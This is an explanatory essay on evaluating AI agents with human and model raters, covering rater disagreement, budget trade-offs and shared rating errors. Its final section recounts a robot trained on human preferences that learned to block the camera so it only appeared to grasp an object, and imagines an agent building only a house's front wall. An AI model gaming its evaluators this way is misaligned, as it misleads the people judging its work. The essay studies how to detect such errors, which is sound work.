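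Each agent wins three of its six votes, so all three have the same average rank and the same Bradley–Terry strength. These equal scores imply that every match is even, although each has a two-to-one winner. Adding raters in the same proportions does not change these results. In a knockout contest, the agent that sits out the first match would win.

Stating a weight for each criterion breaks the cycle. A wins if style counts for 50 per cent, completeness for 30 and care for 20, but B wins if style and completeness swap weights. The choice of weights decides the contest, although everyone can see that choice. Organisers who don't want to impose weights can publish the result for each pair alongside the scores, so readers can spot a cycle.

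### Settling disagreement or preserving it

Research teams often treat disagreement as error. They take a majority vote, ask a senior rater to decide, or discard the item. For example, the original release of HelpSteer2, a collection of rated language model answers, left out pairs on which raters disagreed strongly.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this practice assumes a single correct answer and neglects genuine variation. People may disagree because the question is subjective or because several answers are plausible. Resolving such disagreement removes information from the data, the models trained on it and the tests of those models.

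Zhang and colleagues later looked for the causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2, including the discarded pairs, and in a similar collection called MultiPref. Raters preferred different answers in 24 per cent of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39 per cent in MultiPref, after the researchers excluded pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each:

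| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest because they inferred the causes from the answers. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so a reader can easily attribute a disagreement to length when a careless click caused it. Asking some of the raters again would have been a better test.

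Zhang and colleagues' results show that ignoring disagreement among raters causes problems. Developers use people's comparisons of answers to train reward models, which predict the preferred answer and then guide the training of a language model. The standard reward models in the study favoured one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. Automated judges had a similar fault, sometimes penalising a language model for asking what an ambiguous request meant even though people were divided about whether it should ask.

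There is still a good case for resolving some disagreements. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or other mistakes, and as signal if raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. If 30 per cent of raters say that a pen has no gate when the gate is plainly visible, their answers are noise, and keeping them in the dataset doesn't preserve a useful minority view.

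Whether an adjudicator should settle a disagreement depends on the question, and one form can contain both questions of fact and questions of taste. Someone can rewatch the video to establish whether the pen has a gate. An adjudicator who decides which house looks better only adds another opinion, and the final label then hides the disagreement. A competition needs a winner, but the organisers can choose one by majority and still publish how the votes were divided.

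Cost is a fair objection to collecting many opinions. *Who and What?* (2026) supports preserving disagreement but concedes that collecting many ratings per item can be a problem for groups with little funding. However, publishing the individual answers a team has already collected costs almost nothing and lets others combine them differently.

### More items or more raters per item

A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could have one person rate each of 1,000 recordings, or ten people rate each of 100. Recent studies seem to support opposite choices.

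In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended this work to questions with separate categories, such as whether a comment is toxic. They simulated one model whose answers varied exactly as people's do and a slightly worse one, then checked how often a test identified the better model.

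The table shows the results of one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings. It compares the models on how often their most common answer matches people's, and on how closely the full spread of their answers matches the spread of people's answers.

| Raters per item | Items | Better model ahead on most common answer | Better model ahead on spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
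| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

When the models are compared by their most common answers, the better model loses its lead because the simulation drew more answers from each model as it added raters. With 250 answers per item, both models' most common answer usually matches people's, so they often tie.

Pandita and colleagues found that, across all their datasets, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026) use this finding in *Building better AI benchmarks* to advise researchers to collect more items if they care about the majority's answer, and more ratings per item if they care about the range of opinion.

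This advice doesn't transfer easily to agents. For one dataset, the best use of 1,000 ratings was 140 raters per item, which leaves only seven items. That can work in a simulation where the worse model is a little worse on every item, but a real agent may build well on plains and fail completely on hillsides, and a test on seven worlds could easily miss that. Adding raters in the simulation also added answers from the models, whereas 140 people watching one recording of an agent see only one attempt.

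The simulations also treated the ratings of different items as independent, although each person usually rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption. In a dataset where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures. In a dataset about chatbot safety, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on two measures.

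Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend the opposite, one rating for each document rather than two ratings for half as many. Their problem is closer to ranking agents, because professional translators rated the output of 13 to 15 translation systems. The researchers simulated repeated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings and measured how often a repeat kept every significant difference between systems in the same direction.

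Riley and colleagues' data suggest why variety matters. The rank correlation between two raters' rankings of the English–Chinese systems averaged only 0.29 for a single document, but 0.85 across all the documents they shared. Riley and colleagues also advise giving one rater all the systems' translations of the same document, so that no system gains an advantage from a lenient rater.

Much of the conflict disappears if the number of raters per item is kept separate from the number of different people who take part. When raters share the work evenly, the error in an agent's average score, relative to the other agents, has a variance of roughly

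$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NK},$$

where $P$ is the number of different people, $N$ the number of items and $K$ the number of ratings per item. The three variances describe how much people differ in their liking for the agent, how much its relative performance changes from item to item, and the remaining noise. A fixed budget fixes $NK$. Increasing $P$ and $N$ reduces the error, while having several people rate the same item doesn't help by itself.

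In the emoji study, each model received 870 ratings from three people. The published variances imply a standard error of about 0.15 points for a model's average, which is large when the models' averages span 0.34 points. If 30 people had each rated 29 of the 290 sentences, the same number of ratings would have given a standard error of about 0.06. To rank agents reliably, a competition should therefore use many raters and many worlds, and have several people rate the same smaller set of recordings to measure agreement.

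Reporting how raters split on one house does require many raters for that house. A share of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 30 points with ten raters and about 10 points with 100.

### Errors that all raters share

None of these methods can detect a mistake that all the raters make. A well-known example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. In their method, a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. A program learns a reward function from these choices, and the agent trains to earn that reward.

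OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw a flat picture and could not easily judge the distance between the hand and the object. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

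Ten people watching the same clips would probably have agreed that the robot had grasped the object. If some had watched from the side, they would have disagreed with the others, and that disagreement would have been a useful warning.

Raters can also share a mistaken idea of what they are measuring. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of judging pupils' engagement by whether they raise their hands.

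Automated judges are particularly likely to share errors, because they may have similar training data or instructions. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on questions that 100 people had also answered. The nine models together provided only about as much information as two independent judges. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation $\rho$, then $k$ judges are worth

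$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when $\rho$ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.3. *JABER* (2026), a method for combining ratings by people and models, therefore treats agreement as possible evidence of either a correct answer or a shared bias.

To find a shared error, researchers need information that the raters didn't have. For the robot, they could check whether the simulator recorded contact between the hand and the object. Similarly, a Minecraft agent could build only the front wall of a house and give a tour that never goes round the back. Every rater might call it a house, but the game's record of the blocks would show that three walls are missing.
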